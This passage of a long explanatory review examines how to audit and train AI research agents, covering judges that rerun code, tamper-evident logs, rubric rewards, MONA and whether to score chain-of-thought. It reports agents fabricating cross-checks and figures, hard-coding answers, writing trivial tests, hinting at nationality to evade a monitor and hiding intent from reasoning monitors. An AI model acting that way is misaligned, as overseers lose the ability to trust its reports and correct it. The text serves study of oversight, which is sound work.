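Another agent reported cross-checking its analysis of two historical texts against a catalogue of 30 passages from one and 14 from the other, but its code contained no such catalogue. An automatic grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave this work full marks. A third report gave a compressed model's energy use as 596 picojoules, but the agent's results file had 1,191.4, the same as for the uncompressed model. In all three cases, the evidence of the error was in files the agent had produced.

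The researchers therefore told their judge, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 with access to all these files, to rerun calculations that needed little compute when a claim looked suspicious. On 50 trajectories that experts had also marked, the judge agreed with them on specific faults with a kappa of 0.75 and found 80.7% of the faults. Opus 5 reading only the transcript in a single call had a kappa of 0.53 and found 63.5%. The researchers conclude, plausibly, that a judge needs the files, but their judge also had a detailed rubric and many turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files. They had also used the same 50 trajectories to refine their list of faults.

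Rerunning a program doesn't always reveal how it got its answer. One agent had to search for the best way to arrange an error-correcting code for a quantum computer. It submitted a program that contained a real search but skipped it by default and printed a stored answer. A judge who reran the program would get the reported answer. To find the problem, the judge would have to check which part of the program had run.

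Rerunning an agent's whole project can also cast doubt on honest work, because an honest result may not recur. In the honesty experiment, a new training run might give a lying rate of 14% instead of 12% by chance. A judge should therefore treat rescoring saved answers differently from training new copies. Scoring the 5,000 saved answers again (500 questions, two copies, five repeats) takes little effort and should give the same figure every time, unless the scoring involves chance. Training new copies takes much more effort and helps show how stable the effect is, but a somewhat different result is not a sign of fraud.

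### Transcripts too long to read

Some transcripts contained more than 4 million characters, or roughly a million tokens. The judge used a small program to extract a timeline, find particular commands and trace how files had changed, rather than reading these transcripts in full. It treated the files left on disk as more authoritative than a reconstruction from the log. Judging sessions could last up to 90 minutes, or three and a half hours in some cases. At the 90-minute limit, judging all 800 trajectories would take 1,200 hours of session time, and training an agent could require many more trajectories.

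A developer can probably check only a sample of the figures. Random checks will usually miss a single invented figure, so a judge should always recalculate the figures that the conclusion depends on, such as the 30% and the 12%, and sample the rest.

### Records designed for a judge

A developer can require an agent to keep a more orderly record, instead of searching through everything it did. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which stores each hypothesis as a separate entry with its own history. The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability of being true, and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can declare the hypothesis supported only once the probability reaches 0.8, and refuted only once it falls to 0.2. In one run, the agent started a hypothesis about crystal structures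 at 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a later piece of evidence, and marked it refuted.

Nobody can delete entries through the protocol, and each entry includes a digest of the one before it. If anyone alters an old entry, the digests after it no longer match. This protects the record only if someone other than the agent holds a copy of the latest digest, since whoever controls the whole file could recompute the digests.

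Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with one that made ordinary plans, running each three times. The ordinary agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The difference between the two agents is partly built in, because the protocol gives their agent a tool for updating beliefs and the count includes each use. They didn't measure whether the protocol led to more correct conclusions. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was refuted, and they acknowledge that their agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough.

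The protocol makes the record easier to read, but the agent still decides what goes into it. It chooses each new probability and certifies its own calculations as trustworthy. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent did calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis, so a judge who read only the orderly record would have missed them. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that programs or an independent agent could check the evidence. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes a similar system, which keeps a list of unresolved conflicts and checks the final conclusion against the accumulated record.

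A stricter design limits what the agent can change. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, uses four files. The first contains the instructions, the second a scoring program, and the third a script with the method the agent is trying out. The agent may edit only the script. The fourth file is a log with a row for every attempt, including those that crashed or did worse. The agent edits the script, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise.

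Shin used this to look for better ways of combining 23 economists' forecasts of euro area growth. Three searches made 661 attempts in total. He then tested the winning methods once on later data that was not in the agents' files.

| Search | Error on the data used in the search, compared with a simple average of the forecasts | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (232 attempts) | 14% lower | 5% lower |
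| 2 (228 attempts) | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 (201 attempts) | 19% lower | 9% higher |

With only 36 quarters of later data, none of the improvements was statistically significant. But the log shows when each search drifted from the original method and in what direction, which the final scores don't reveal. The agent had been told not to combine its method with others, though it was also encouraged to combine earlier near-misses and try radical ideas if it got stuck.

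In Shin's procedure the agent writes the log, so a run it failed to log would leave no row, although Shin describes the trail as automatic and complete. The rows that do exist are easier to verify, because anyone can rerun a saved script and compare the score. Shin writes in the main text that the system saves every script the agent tried, but in the appendix he commits only to saving those it kept. A judge needs the rejected scripts too, since the number and variety of failed attempts affect how much a success means.

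### Testing whether the research mattered

Even a complete and true record may describe experiments that contributed nothing to the result. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose the Discovery Certification Protocol to test for this. It has three stages:

1. A sealed test confirms that the agent's result is better than a baseline.
2. New agents get the same starting information, tools, budget and web pages as the original agent, but none of its experimental results. If any of them matches the original score within a small margin, the claim fails.
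3. Pairs of agents continue from the same point in the work. One of each pair gets true experimental feedback and the other gets empty messages, which shows whether the feedback helps.

In one test, the agent had to work out how four modelling choices affected predictions about the resistance of yacht hulls. It scored 0.77, and none of 96 new agents reached the required 0.72. The best got 0.46. With no successes in n attempts, the highest success rate compatible with the data, at 99% confidence, is

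upper limit = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 96 attempts this is 4.7%. The test could still miss a rare route to the result. If a new agent had a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, all 96 attempts would fail 38% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of discovery than it sounds. The original agent's submission included eight measured values that the evaluator had inserted directly. The new agents had no access to these values, so their failure mainly shows that the measurements were useful. When agents started again, only 9 of the 30 with true feedback reached the original score, and none of the 30 without it did. Ning and colleagues called this stage inconclusive. They also ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates.

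The protocol has stricter rules than the other designs about who holds the evidence, because it is designed for cases where whoever makes the claim may be trying to game the audit. In a formal audit, an independent body, similar to the laboratory's independent quality unit, would hold the sealed test and secure the records before the work starts, so that it could detect missing runs or a substituted model. But the protocol needs a result that a program can score, so a company could apply it only to measurable goals, such as reducing lies on a fixed set of questions.

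### What no record contains

An audit trail can't show evidence that the agent never looked for, such as the refusal counts in the honesty experiment. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* makes a similar point about ideas. Software can refuse to accept a report until the agent has dealt with a flaw that it noted, but if the agent never considered a second explanation, the record contains nothing for the software to act on. A judge needs the plan or knowledge of the subject to notice such a gap.

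Records also leave out reasons. A log can show that the agent chose these 500 questions after reading 3,000 others, but not whether it chose them because they were realistic or because the changed copy did well on them. The agent's later explanation may be false or incomplete. Shin points out a related gap in his own test, which hid data from the later period from the agent's files. The language model may still remember economic events from that period.

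A judge can sometimes infer an agent's reason for a choice from its behaviour by rerunning it, as Gunsilius and colleagues did. For the 500 questions, a developer could run the agent many times, sometimes letting it see the two copies' answers before it chose. If it picked more flattering questions when it had seen the answers, they influenced the choice, whatever explanation it gave. This method takes many runs to examine one decision. Reading the agent's private reasoning might take fewer, but whether a developer should score that reasoning is a question about training.

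## How would an AI researcher be trained on its method?

To train an agent on its method, a developer has to give numerical scores to its plans, records and claims thousands of times. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this with research plans that nobody carried out. Running every plan would be slow and expensive, and in medicine it could harm patients. The researchers instead trained a model on the kind of criticism that supervisors often give a student's plan before the first experiment.

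### Turning papers into rubrics

To create the training goals, a language model read published papers and picked out up to three insights from each that it hadn't come across before. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the problem as it stood before the insight, including any constraints the researchers faced. It also wrote 15 requirements that any good plan should meet, leaving out trivial details and unpredictable results, and a reference plan based on the paper. A second model cut the 15 requirements to 10, scored everything and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning and 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, plus another set from medicine.

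One goal was to design a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Some of the goal's ten requirements repeat it, such as the requirement that the system run without human help. Others add to it, such as the requirement about how the system decides when to stop rewriting.

The model being trained, the planner, sees only the goal. The grader also sees the ten requirements and the reference plan, which makes grading a plan much easier than writing one. The grader is a frozen copy of the planner from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model or human grading.

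For each requirement, the grader reads the relevant part of the plan and lists which of seven general guidelines it breaks. A plan should:

- address every criterion
- be specific
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid wasted effort
- raise no ethical problems
- be consistent throughout

The plan meets a requirement only if this list of violations is empty. The reward is

reward = (requirements met / 10) − (1 if the plan breaks the format rules, otherwise 0)

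A plan that meets six of the ten requirements scores 0.6. If it also breaks the format rules, it scores −0.4.

The training algorithm has the planner write eight plans for the same goal. It then adjusts the planner's weights to make plans that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If the average is 0.4, a plan that scored 0.6 becomes more likely and one that scored 0.2 becomes less likely. The difficulty of the goal therefore cancels out, as does any leniency that raises all eight scores equally. A grader's mistakes do damage when they favour some of the eight plans over others. If the grader overrates detail, for instance, training will favour the more detailed plans.

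In early experiments, the plans grew much longer during training. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement, and language models used as judges also tend to rate long answers higher. Goel and colleagues did not limit the planner's thinking, but they limited the plan itself to 750 words and treated anything longer as a violation of the format rules.

### What the experts thought of the plans

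At the end of the project, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 45 minutes on each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for 2.

| Criterion | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
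|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The overall score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the rubrics' requirements as necessary for a good plan.

The last two rows suggest that training made the plans more complicated. As training went on, the frozen grader scored the plans as wasting less effort, while a stronger model not used in training scored them as wasting more. The two graders' overall scores moved together until about step 120, after which the frozen grader's kept rising and the stronger model's did not keep up. The later plans contained superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used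 the model from step 100. A company training its most capable model would have no stronger model to check it with, so Goel and colleagues say that human experts would have to do the checking.

The 73.4% figure for better results is the experts' guess, because nobody ran the planned experiments, and reviewers who read plans are not very reliable. A fairer reading is that training on a rubric produced plans that experts find more thorough, which is useful but doesn't show that the plans work better.

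The rubrics also depend on someone having already solved the problem. One requirement was that the documentation system should learn by trial and error, as people do with a new tool. The published paper took that approach, and a sound plan that took another would lose a point on the rubric. Research on an open question has no published solution to take requirements from, so a developer would have to rely on general guidelines, ask experts to write a rubric, or hope that the planner's skill carries over from solved problems.

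There is some evidence on the first and last of these options. In a test on a smaller model, training on both the rubrics and the guidelines raised the share of requirements met from 12.0% to 29.7%. Training on the guidelines alone raised it to 20.9%, about half the gain. A model trained only on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine learning goals. But other language models assigned all of these scores, and when models judged the plans the experts had compared, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa of 0.30).

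### Rewarding execution and inference

Training can also reward the work that comes after a study's plan. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about data tables, and based part of its reward on how well its claims followed from its computations.

The agent writes code, and the system automatically records which results came from which data. To state a fact, the agent must attach a sentence to a result in the program's memory. To draw a conclusion, it must name the earlier claims that support it and give a reason. This produces a graph in which a reader can trace each final claim back to the raw data.

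In the honesty experiment, the agent would load the saved answers and calculate lying rates of 30% and 12%. It would attach a claim to each figure, such as "the changed copy lied on 12% of the questions", and from these two claims infer that the changed copy lied less. The reward for a run is the sum of three terms:

reward = (share of steps whose code ran) + (average mark for the inferences) + (score for the final answer)

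A separate model gives each inference +1 if its conclusion follows from the claims it cites and −0.5 if it doesn't. If the code ran in nine of ten steps and three of four inferences were valid, the first two terms would be 0.9 and (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. Because the second term is an average, the agent could raise it by adding trivial valid inferences. Four of them would raise it from 0.625 to 0.81.

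Jin and colleagues measured how many of the claims in an agent's answers could be traced to its evidence. Their small model reached 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for the best of the other agents, which ran on GPT-5.4. They also trained a version on the final answer alone:

| Version of the agent | Overall score on the tasks | Claims traceable to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 85.3% |
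| Trained on the final answer only | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Trained on all three terms | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Training on outcomes alone made the agent worse on both measures. The full reward improved both only slightly, because the agent had already learned to build these graphs from about 36,000 examples produced by a stronger model. Traceable claims aren't necessarily useful. A version that had learned the individual operations but never seen a whole task scored only 37.8 on the tasks, even though 95% of its claims were traceable.

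The third term needs a known answer, which a company testing an open question wouldn't have. The researchers didn't test the first two terms on their own. Code that runs can still be the wrong code. The system checks that a claim is attached to a real result, but not that it describes the result correctly, so the agent could attach "the model lies to the public 12% of the time" to the same 12%. Jin and colleagues point out that an auditor could at least find the misleading sentence, because it would be at one place in the graph.

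### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every step credit for the rewards that come after it. This helps an agent plan, but it also teaches it to use early steps to make later ones look good. A process reward has the same problem if a developer adds up the scores for all the steps.

Suppose the honesty experiment has two steps, and a judge scores each one. In the first, the agent chooses the 500 questions. In the second, it trains and tests the copies and writes up the result. The agent can choose realistic questions or ones it expects to make the changed copy look good. The judge scores the realistic questions slightly higher. But it also gives a higher score to a write-up that reports a large effect, like the human reviewers who scored a method higher when they liked the result.

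| Choice of questions | Mark for the choice | Mark for the write-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

An agent trained on the total of its marks learns to choose flattering questions, even though the judge marked that choice down. Training each step only on its own mark teaches the agent to choose realistic questions, even if the judge doesn't notice that the flattering ones caused the impressive result.

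Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards have no effect on how training adjusts an earlier step. But an agent trained only on immediate rewards might never do anything whose benefits come later, such as saving the raw answers for a refusal count. So the judge also forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the project, and adds the forecast to the reward:

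ordinary reward for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA reward for step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i, T is the last step and aᵢ is the judge's forecast, called the approval. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the judge can foresee.

In one experiment, an agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers scored the tests for being correct but not for being thorough, and scored the code by the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

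Another agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan after reading only the rewritten version. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at nationality through tone and scored far above 70%, although a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. With MONA training, the agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

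The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's forecast in the loan task with the actual result when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The agent soon learned to rewrite applications to include hints that the frozen copy would act on. Step labels computed from final answers, as in mathematics, would cause the same problem. Goel's recipe avoids it because each plan is a single step and the planner can't change the rubric.

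### The cost in capability

An agent trained on approval won't learn good moves that its judge can't recognise as good. The usual example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. A judge forecasting how the move would turn out would have scored it badly, and the agent would have stopped trying it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for very capable systems that people can't reliably supervise. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest trying closer monitoring first.

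Critics think the drawback could be much larger. An agent trained only on approval has no reason to care whether the project succeeds, so only the judge's approval steers its work toward success. Suppose the agent in the honesty experiment has read 3,000 answers and suspects that its lie detector misreads sarcasm. It proposes to spend an hour relabelling 40 of them. A judge who hasn't read the answers can't easily tell this proposal from many others that sound equally sensible. To reward it reliably, the judge would need to learn much of what the agent knows, which could take as long as doing the work. The problem is worst for steps meant to find something out, because their value often depends on a hunch that the agent can't fully justify.

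Defenders reply that a judge who can see the project's history will usually spot a bad step and approve a correction next, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. The agent could also explain each proposal before the judge scores it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this option but warn that it gives the agent more chance to mislead the judge within a single step, which MONA does not prevent. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write code that simply looks up the expected answer to each test.

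Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that the judge can evaluate accurately. For research, the plan is a natural first step, because a judge can mark it before any results exist. Execution could be divided into training, testing and analysis, though each extra step gives the judge another chance to fault sound work.

MONA removes a reason for an agent to scheme across steps, but it can't guarantee that the agent won't. The agent may have picked up goals about the future from other parts of its training, and training it on approval for the next step won't necessarily remove them. Critics and defenders mostly agree on this but disagree about how much risk remains.

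### Whether to score private reasoning

Before acting, a modern language model usually writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which the user may not see. Reading it would help a judge of method, because it may contain the real reason for a choice. For example, the agent in the honesty experiment might write "these questions will make the changed copy look better" and then choose those questions. A developer could give such runs a low reward.

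Training would then make the whole run less likely, including the choice and the sentence. The agent can avoid the low reward by choosing better questions or by leaving out the sentence, and the second may be easier to learn. If it learns to leave out the sentence, the developer has the same bad choice and less evidence of it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

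OpenAI depends on this evidence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring, and storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

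OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Even if the accident did little harm, it is weak evidence about the effects of a reward that deliberately scores reasoning throughout training.

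A developer can still read the reasoning without scoring it. If it shows that agents have found a way to cheat, the developer can repair the task or the grader. But if the developer discards every run with suspicious reasoning and trains on the rest, the effect is much the same as scoring the reasoning.

What remains is everything the agent does and everything it submits:

| What the developer scores | A question for the judge in the honesty experiment | What the answer can't reveal |
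|---|---|---|
| Actions | Did the agent test both copies with and without pressure? | Whether it would have done so if nobody were marking |
| Code | Does the control copy get the same training settings? | Whether the agent tried other settings for a good reason |
| Data and results | Do the saved answers give 30% and 12%? | Whether the 500 questions resemble real use |
| Stated reasons | Does the plan justify the choice of questions? | Whether that was the actual reason |

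The agent writes the reasons in a plan or report for a reader, unlike its private reasoning. Scoring those reasons may make them more persuasive than true, but the developer still has the private reasoning as a separate source of evidence. Goel's planner worked this way. It could think at unlimited length, and the grader marked a short plan. Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it stays candid, though, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the report, and a habit learned in one may spread to the other.

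### Checking the reward against known answers

A developer who rewards method needs to know whether the judge still gives high marks to good research after months of training. The developer can test this by mixing in problems whose answers it has but the agent and the judge don't. It rewards the agent for method on these problems, as on the others, and uses the answers only to check the judge.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 training problems have hidden answers. The judge gives high marks to the agent's work on 50 of them, and 40 of those conclusions are right. Of the 50 with low marks, 25 are right. The marks are informative, because work with high marks is right 30 percentage points more often. If this gap fell to 5 points later in training, the agent would probably have learned to get high marks without doing sound research. The gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so 100 problems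 could reveal a fall from 30 points to 5 but not a fall from 30 to 20.

Some of the hidden problems should have disappointing answers. The developer could give the agent data in which the extra training has no effect, perhaps by secretly using two identical copies of the model. If honest reports of no effect get lower marks than false claims of success, the judge is rewarding positive results.

The ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents could serve as hidden problems, since each has a benchmark that the agents never saw. But problems with known answers tend to be well defined. A judge that does well on them might still do badly on vaguer questions, such as what an honesty test implies about a deployed model. The agent must also be unable to recognise the hidden problems, or it could work carefully only on those.

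Bowkis and colleagues propose two test-beds that come closer to the difficult cases. One uses tasks that only experts in a field can judge. Non-experts supervise the agent, using the rubric or other help being tested, and experts then check their judgments. For instance, software engineers could mark a statistical analysis using a rubric, and statisticians could check the marks. This imitates a future in which nobody has enough expertise to judge the agent directly. It can't test for mistakes that experts share, because the experts' verdicts are treated as correct.

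The other test-bed uses research published after the agent's training data ends, so the agent hasn't seen it. The agent gets the question, a judge marks its method, and the developer compares its conclusion with the published one. More such research would be available for older models, because more results have appeared since their training. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from part of a completed project and comparing its next steps with what the researchers did next.

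Published findings make an imperfect answer key, since many don't replicate and a sound study that contradicted one could be right. A developer would do better to use findings that others have tried to replicate, including some that didn't hold up, so that the agent can't do well by always predicting success.

Both test-beds would also help developers who train agents on easier tasks instead. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because a developer can score those predictions. The hope is that this makes the agent better at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad tests. The developer can't tell this from the agent's predictions, and would need an independent way to judge the experiments it designs.

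Bowkis and colleagues suggest a further exercise that doesn't need an existing answer key. One team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. The organisers know where the errors are, so they can see which kinds the second team fails to find. But an agent trained on a judge's marks may develop errors that nobody told it to make, and this exercise would miss those.

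## Does rewarding the steps produce ritual instead of insight?

An agent trained on a judge's marks could learn to take every step the judge asks for and still do poor research. Critics of process rewards make two objections. The ritual objection is that people and models learn to copy the visible steps of a good method without achieving their purpose. The insight objection is that discoveries come from hunches, odd questions and broken rules, so rewarding method would discourage discovery even if the judge never made a mistake. Researchers have tested the ritual objection fairly directly, but there is less evidence on the insight objection.

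### The null ritual

The best-documented case of ritual in research comes from psychology. Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, describes a procedure that he calls the null ritual:

1. State a null hypothesis of no difference, without saying what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. If the p-value is below 0.05, reject the null hypothesis and accept your own.
3. Always do this.

Textbook writers assembled the significance-testing procedure from two rival theories. Ronald Fisher thought researchers should use judgement to choose the null hypothesis and the threshold in each case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted researchers, before the experiment, to state a specific second hypothesis and choose a balance between false alarms and missed effects. The textbook version dropped the judgement that both theories required. Few psychology articles used significance tests before 1940. By 1955,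 more than 80% of the articles in four leading journals did, and today the figure is close to 100%.

Many people who use the test misunderstand it. Gigerenzer combined surveys that asked, for example, whether a result with p = 0.01 would be significant again in 99% of repeats. This is false. Half of the repeats will be significant if the effect is real and the study has a 50% chance of detecting it, and 5% will be if there is no effect. Among academic psychologists, 20% of those who taught statistics or methodology and 39% of the others believed the false claim, as did 66% of students. In the two surveys with known response rates, 7% and 10% of the people contacted replied, and people who understood statistics were probably more likely to reply.

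Gigerenzer uses these results to separate two explanations of bad research. Either scientists understand good method but knowingly depart from it to get published, or they sincerely believe in the ritual. He points out that strategic scientists should want large studies, which have a better chance of a significant result, yet the typical psychology study's chance of detecting a medium-sized effect hasn't improved in 50 years. He also notes that when the journal editor Geoffrey Loftus asked for graphs and confidence intervals instead of routine p-values, many researchers refused to drop their p-values.

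Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. A strategic researcher might prefer many small studies, since each is a new chance of a lucky result, and Loftus's contributors still had to please other editors. But the difference between gaming and habit matters for AI agents. A better judge may correct an agent that is only gaming the judge, but an agent that has learned a procedure as a habit may carry it into work that nobody scores, including work where it is useless. In the honesty experiment, for example, repeating the training five times helps because chance affects training. An agent could learn to repeat everything five times, even a calculation that gives the same answer every time, and report the perfect agreement as evidence.

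Auditing can produce ritual in whole organisations. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that the growing demand for audits exceeds what audits can do, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine. Auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its work, so the organisation puts effort into making those systems easy to check. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) examines why such practices keep spreading despite the criticism. Part of his answer is that keeping an audit trail shapes the habits of the people keeping it. Rewarding an agent for good records would shape its habits deliberately, which is fine as long as the records serve the research.

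### Paying for what can be measured

Economists can explain why scored work crowds out the rest without assuming that anyone is confused or dishonest. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the others.

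Suppose the agent in the honesty experiment has ten hours. It can divide them between work the rubric asks for, such as repeats and error bars, and reading the answers for problems the rubric doesn't list, such as refusals. Suppose also that the study's value is the product of the hours spent on each, because neither is much use alone, and that the judge gives one point for each hour of rubric work.

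| Hours on rubric items | Hours reading the answers | Reward | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The agent gets the most reward by producing a worthless study. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured accurately, because most workers will put some effort into every part of the job without being paid for each one. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is to leave some of its work out of training and rely on habits it already has.

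The result holds only if the tasks compete. If a rewarded task makes an unrewarded one easier, rewarding it helps both. For example, an agent that has saved every raw answer can check them for refusals more quickly. A developer writing a rubric should therefore prefer steps that help with the work the judge can't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. One agent could run experiments under a strict rubric while a second, with weaker rewards, reads the results and looks for problems.

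*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI training. The paper emphasises that, unlike an ordinary employer, a developer knows exactly how the score works, which should make it easier to predict which parts of the work an agent will neglect. The longer plans that Goel and colleagues' planner wrote during training are a mild example of this neglect, since length helped with the rubric and the experts' complaints about needless steps did not affect the reward.

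### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have tried to improve results by requiring a fixed set of steps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team checks some before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients before a surgical checklist was introduced with about 4,000 after, at eight hospitals around the world. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share who received all six of the safety measures tracked rose from 34% to 57%, so staff were changing what they did as well as filling in a form.

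Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. Hospitals reported using it almost every time. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The plausible range for the odds of a complication ran from 10% lower to 3% higher, which rules out an improvement close to the one in the first study.

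One explanation is ritual. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape favoured it in a commentary on the Ontario study, suggesting that staff ticked the boxes without doing what the items called for. But Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and three months may be too short for a team to change how it works. The original study had no comparison hospitals, so some of its improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. Its hospitals also had local leaders and training, which the Ontario rule didn't require.

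Two other studies make the ritual explanation more credible. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in a random order and trained the staff. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. At a Dutch hospital, van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) found that after the checklist was introduced, the odds of dying fell by more than half for patients whose checklist was completed, but did not fall for patients whose checklist was partly filled in or missing. This comparison is weak, because staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are already in danger. Still, the same checklist seems to have worked where people used it for its purpose and done little where they only had to report using it, a difference nobody could have seen from the reports alone.

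### Answering for the process or for the result

Psychologists have compared people who expect to justify how they reached a decision with people who expect to answer for how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, because once they have committed themselves, they put their effort into defending the decision. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about the process more than about any particular outcome. People must also not know what the audience thinks, because if they do, they tend to adopt its view.

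These findings support marking an agent's plan before there are results, but they are less encouraging about training on those marks. People kept thinking for themselves when they did not know the judge's preferences, and an agent that receives thousands of marks from the same judge learns them.

In most of these experiments people made a few judgements over a short time. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, ran a ten-month forecasting tournament in which more than a thousand people estimated the chances of real events. They randomly assigned the forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, for both or for neither.

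Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Both groups did better than forecasters held accountable for neither. But the forecasters accountable for their reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to other people, whose forecasts improved after reading them. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable only for accuracy.

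This is the most direct human evidence against rewarding process alone, but it comes from a task where events soon showed who was right. Forecasters could therefore learn from their mistakes in ways that no list of good practices anticipated, which an agent working on an uncheckable question can't do. The benefit to readers also applies to a company reading an agent's safety research, because the company is in the same position as those readers.

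De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found a similar limit in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*. Holding people accountable for their process improved their judgement in simple tasks, where each clue adds a fixed amount to the answer. The advantage disappeared in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Having to explain themselves made people more analytical, but analysing clues one at a time doesn't solve complex tasks. Checking whether the control copy got the same training is a simple task in this sense, while judging what a set of honesty tests implies about a deployed model is much closer to a complex one.

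These studies make it credible that rewarding the steps can produce ritual, but they don't show that ritual is inevitable. Scored steps lost their effect where nobody checked whether they served their purpose, and kept at least some of it where training or a real result backed them up.

### Hunches and broken rules

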